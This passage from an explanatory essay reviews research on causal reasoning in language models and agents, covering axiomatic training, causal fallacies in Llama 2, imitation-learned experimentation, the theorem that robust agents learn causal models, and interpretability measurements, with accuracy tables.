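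These doubts matter less for another set of questions, some of which were about chains involving invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". GPT-4 answered all six of these correctly without worked examples. Its only two mistakes in the set were on questions that included familiar things, such as melting poles. GPT-4 is unlikely to have read what a Quab causes, so it had to apply the rule to the statements in the prompt.

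In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on such rules. The model had 67 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, and a vocabulary of 69 characters and words. It was trained on about 175,000 examples, each containing the arrows in a graph of three to six variables, a question about whether one variable causes another, and the answer.

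They also trained models on d-separation, the general rule for deciding from a causal graph whether two variables are independent given the values of certain others. The table shows accuracy on graphs with many branches, which were not in the trained models' training data, and guessing would give 50%.

| Accuracy on branching graphs | 5 variables | 8 variables | 12 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does X cause Y?** | | | |
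| Small model, trained only on simple chains | 72% | 68% | 62% |
| Small model, trained with some arrows reversed | 88% | 79% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| **Are X and Y independent, given certain others?** | | | |
| Small model | 70% | 58% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 47% | 49% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 80% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 54% | 52% |

The variables' names were random strings, so the small models can't have relied on facts about them. The models had learned something more general than their examples, especially when the examples were varied. But their accuracy fell as the graphs grew, whereas someone who fully understood the rule about causes could follow the arrows in a graph of any size. Vashishtha and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have learned the same rule from scattered examples on the web, though it evidently did not learn d-separation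 that way.

Training on the rule about causes also raised Llama's F1 score on Corr2Cause from 18 to 37, above GPT-4's 29. This is a modest success, because Llama's accuracy was still only 70%, lower than if it had always answered "no".

### Drawing conclusions from what a model has read

In those tests, the prompt contained everything the model needed. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, examined whether a model can draw causal conclusions from evidence in its training data. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 36,000 short descriptions of made-up events, with sentences such as "event10 happened before event12". Then they tested which events the model would identify as causes of others.

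The model learned the order of the words instead of the order of the events. When the training sentences always mentioned the earlier event (X) first, the model judged that X had caused the later event (Y) in 93% of cases if the test was worded "X causes Y", but in 2% if it was worded "Y is caused by X". When the training sentences always mentioned the later event first, as in "Y followed X", the figures were 0% for "X causes Y" and 100% for "Y is caused by X". Versions of Llama 2 with up to 70 billion parameters made the same error.

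The researchers reduced this problem by varying the word order in the training sentences. The table shows what the 7-billion-parameter model could then infer.

| What the training text said | Correct conclusion | Model's accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X happened before Y | Y did not cause X | 77% | 50% |
| X and Y happened in different places | Neither caused the other | 85% | 33% |
| Without X, Y would not have happened | X caused Y | 29% | 33% |
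| Without X, Y would still have happened | X did not cause Y | 54% | 50% |

The third row is the most worrying because it is the but-for test for whether one event caused another, and even the largest version did no better than guessing. The models also tended to commit the post hoc fallacy, as people do, concluding that X caused Y merely because X came first. Larger versions did this more often, but the model did it less often after the researchers added explicit statements about which events had caused which.

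Joshi and colleagues conclude that language models may not infer much causal knowledge beyond what their training text states. Their evidence supports this only for Llama 2, a model from 2023, when it had to answer from memory without rereading the sentences or writing out its reasoning. A person who had skimmed thousands of sentences about numbered events might struggle too. Putting the same counterfactual statements in the prompt would show whether the model lacked the but-for rule or just couldn't retrieve the evidence.

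### Learning to experiment by imitation

A model could also learn a method from its training and then gather the evidence itself. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with an agent, a neural network that chooses actions. They trained it to predict the actions of an expert working with systems of five variables. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see its effects, then used the results to raise one chosen variable as high as possible. The agent took no actions of its own during training.

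In every training example, variable D had no effect on variable E, either directly or through other variables. The researchers then let the agent experiment on new systems in which D strongly affected E. It achieved close to the best possible results, and its choices were closer to the expert's strategy than to simple shortcuts, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value. The agent must therefore have used its own experiments to find a causal link that was absent from every training example.

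It did much worse when it could only observe the variables, as one would expect from the causal hierarchy theorem. More varied training examples also helped. Agents trained on 1,277 different graph structures generalised well, but those trained on only 195 did poorly.

Lampinen and colleagues tried a related task on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In each game, one property mattered (colour, shape or texture), and the model earned a reward for choosing an object that was unique in that property. It could first experiment by changing an object and checking whether choosing it brought a reward. The prompt included four example games, in which only two of the three properties ever mattered. Chinchilla then succeeded in games where the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

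The example games always tested colour first, then shape, then texture, so Chinchilla could copy the choice of experiments but still had to interpret the results. The researchers also picked the best of ten prompts for each condition, though they picked them using games about the two familiar features.

Explanations could even teach the agents something their data left ambiguous. In one experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agents couldn't tell from the rewards which of these mattered. Agents that had also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape when no object was unique in all three. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations may provide the "reference to the world outside the data" that Pearl thought such systems lacked.

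### What adapting to change requires

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent's decisions are close to the best possible under a large enough set of interventions (changes in conditions), it must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever produces the outcomes. The better the decisions, the more accurate the model must be.

Their proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. Take the barometer example, and suppose an agent bets on whether a storm will come without seeing the barometer or the weather. It should bet on a storm whenever the probability is above 0.5. We tell it that someone will either force a storm to happen, with probability q, or else fix the mercury at a low level. The probability of a storm is then:

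q + (1 − q) × 0.26

An ideal agent starts betting on a storm when q passes 0.32. We can calculate from this switching point that the agent puts the probability of a storm at 0.26 when someone fixes the mercury low. If it switches at the same point when someone fixes the mercury high, it treats the mercury as having no effect on storms. Repeating this with air pressure would show that the agent treats pressure as a cause.

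The theorem doesn't show that any particular language model has a causal model. It applies to agents that do nearly as well as possible under every mixture of the interventions it considers, and the models in the drone and greenhouse tests fell far short of that. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the system that determines the outcome. This assumption holds for betting on a storm, but not for giving a drug, because the drug changes the patient.

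Even when an agent meets these conditions, its causal model need only cover the variables that affect its success. The proof shows only that an outsider could reconstruct this model from the agent's decisions, so the agent may not store anything that looks like a causal graph.

The theorem gives researchers a reason to test models under many different interventions. If a model made nearly perfect decisions under all of them, it would not make sense to say that it had only remembered text and had no causal model. Combined with the causal hierarchy theorem, the result also implies that such a model must have had more than observations to learn from, either assumptions about the causes or information about interventions.

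### Looking inside a model

Li and colleagues also looked for causal reasoning in the internal calculations of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using 500 items from METER. They marked the words in each passage that a reader would need to answer the question, then measured how strongly those words influenced the model's processing of the option it chose.

| Average influence of the key evidence | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
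|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | 0.169 | 0.125 |
| Intervention | 0.114 | 0.094 |
| Counterfactual | 0.110 | 0.099 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the model relies less on the passage and more on what it learned in training when a question goes beyond what happened. When they presented the key evidence as a separate part of the prompt, accuracy rose by 2.5 to 4.6 points.

Part of the difference may come from the questions. An intervention or counterfactual question introduces something that isn't in the passage, such as a new treatment, so a good reader would also rely on the passage less. The measurements also show only which words mattered, so they can't show whether the model represented the events as causes and effects.

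A stronger test would resemble the one by Sun and colleagues, who replaced a model's written causal graph with a different one and found that its answers usually changed. Researchers could look for internal activity that corresponds to an arrow in a causal graph, then alter that activity to reverse the arrow. If the model uses this activity as a causal graph, its answers about interventions should change to match the reversed arrow, while unrelated answers stay the same.

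### Are language models only imitators?

In 2023 Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argued that language models are a cultural technology, like writing or libraries. Such technologies pass on what people have already discovered, whereas children make discoveries of their own. A child who wants to know how a machine works experiments with it and changes her mind when it does something unexpected. A language model learns to continue text as people would, whether or not the text is true.

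This view could be right even if models give correct answers. A library could contain every known causal fact, along with instructions for using them, and still produce no new ones. The important cases are questions nobody can answer yet, because there is no answer to imitate and the only way to find one is to test ideas against the world.

But a system can also learn people's methods from text. The agent in Lampinen and colleagues' study learned purely by imitation, yet because it imitated experiments, it could discover causal links absent from its training examples. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik could reply that the agent didn't decide what was worth testing. In a harder version with ten variables, it tested only the five relevant ones, but a cue indicated which five they were, whereas a child exploring a new toy has no such help.

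Companies no longer train language models only to imitate text. After a model learns to predict text, they usually train it further by having it try to solve problems and rewarding good results. Lampinen and colleagues expected this active training to produce more reliable causal strategies than imitation alone.

Training on one task can improve a model's performance on another. Jhaveri and colleagues' Qwen3 models got better at the blicket detector after training on a number game. But those models were still imitating, because they learned from tests that a better prompt had produced. Gains from training can also be fragile, as they were in Wang and colleagues' study of paired questions.

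The strongest models of 2026 have also learned about causes by experimenting, not just from text. GPT-6 Astra repaired some of the faulty systems in ACED-Bench, though it failed on most of them. It had to experiment to find out which controls mattered, because it couldn't have learned that from any text.
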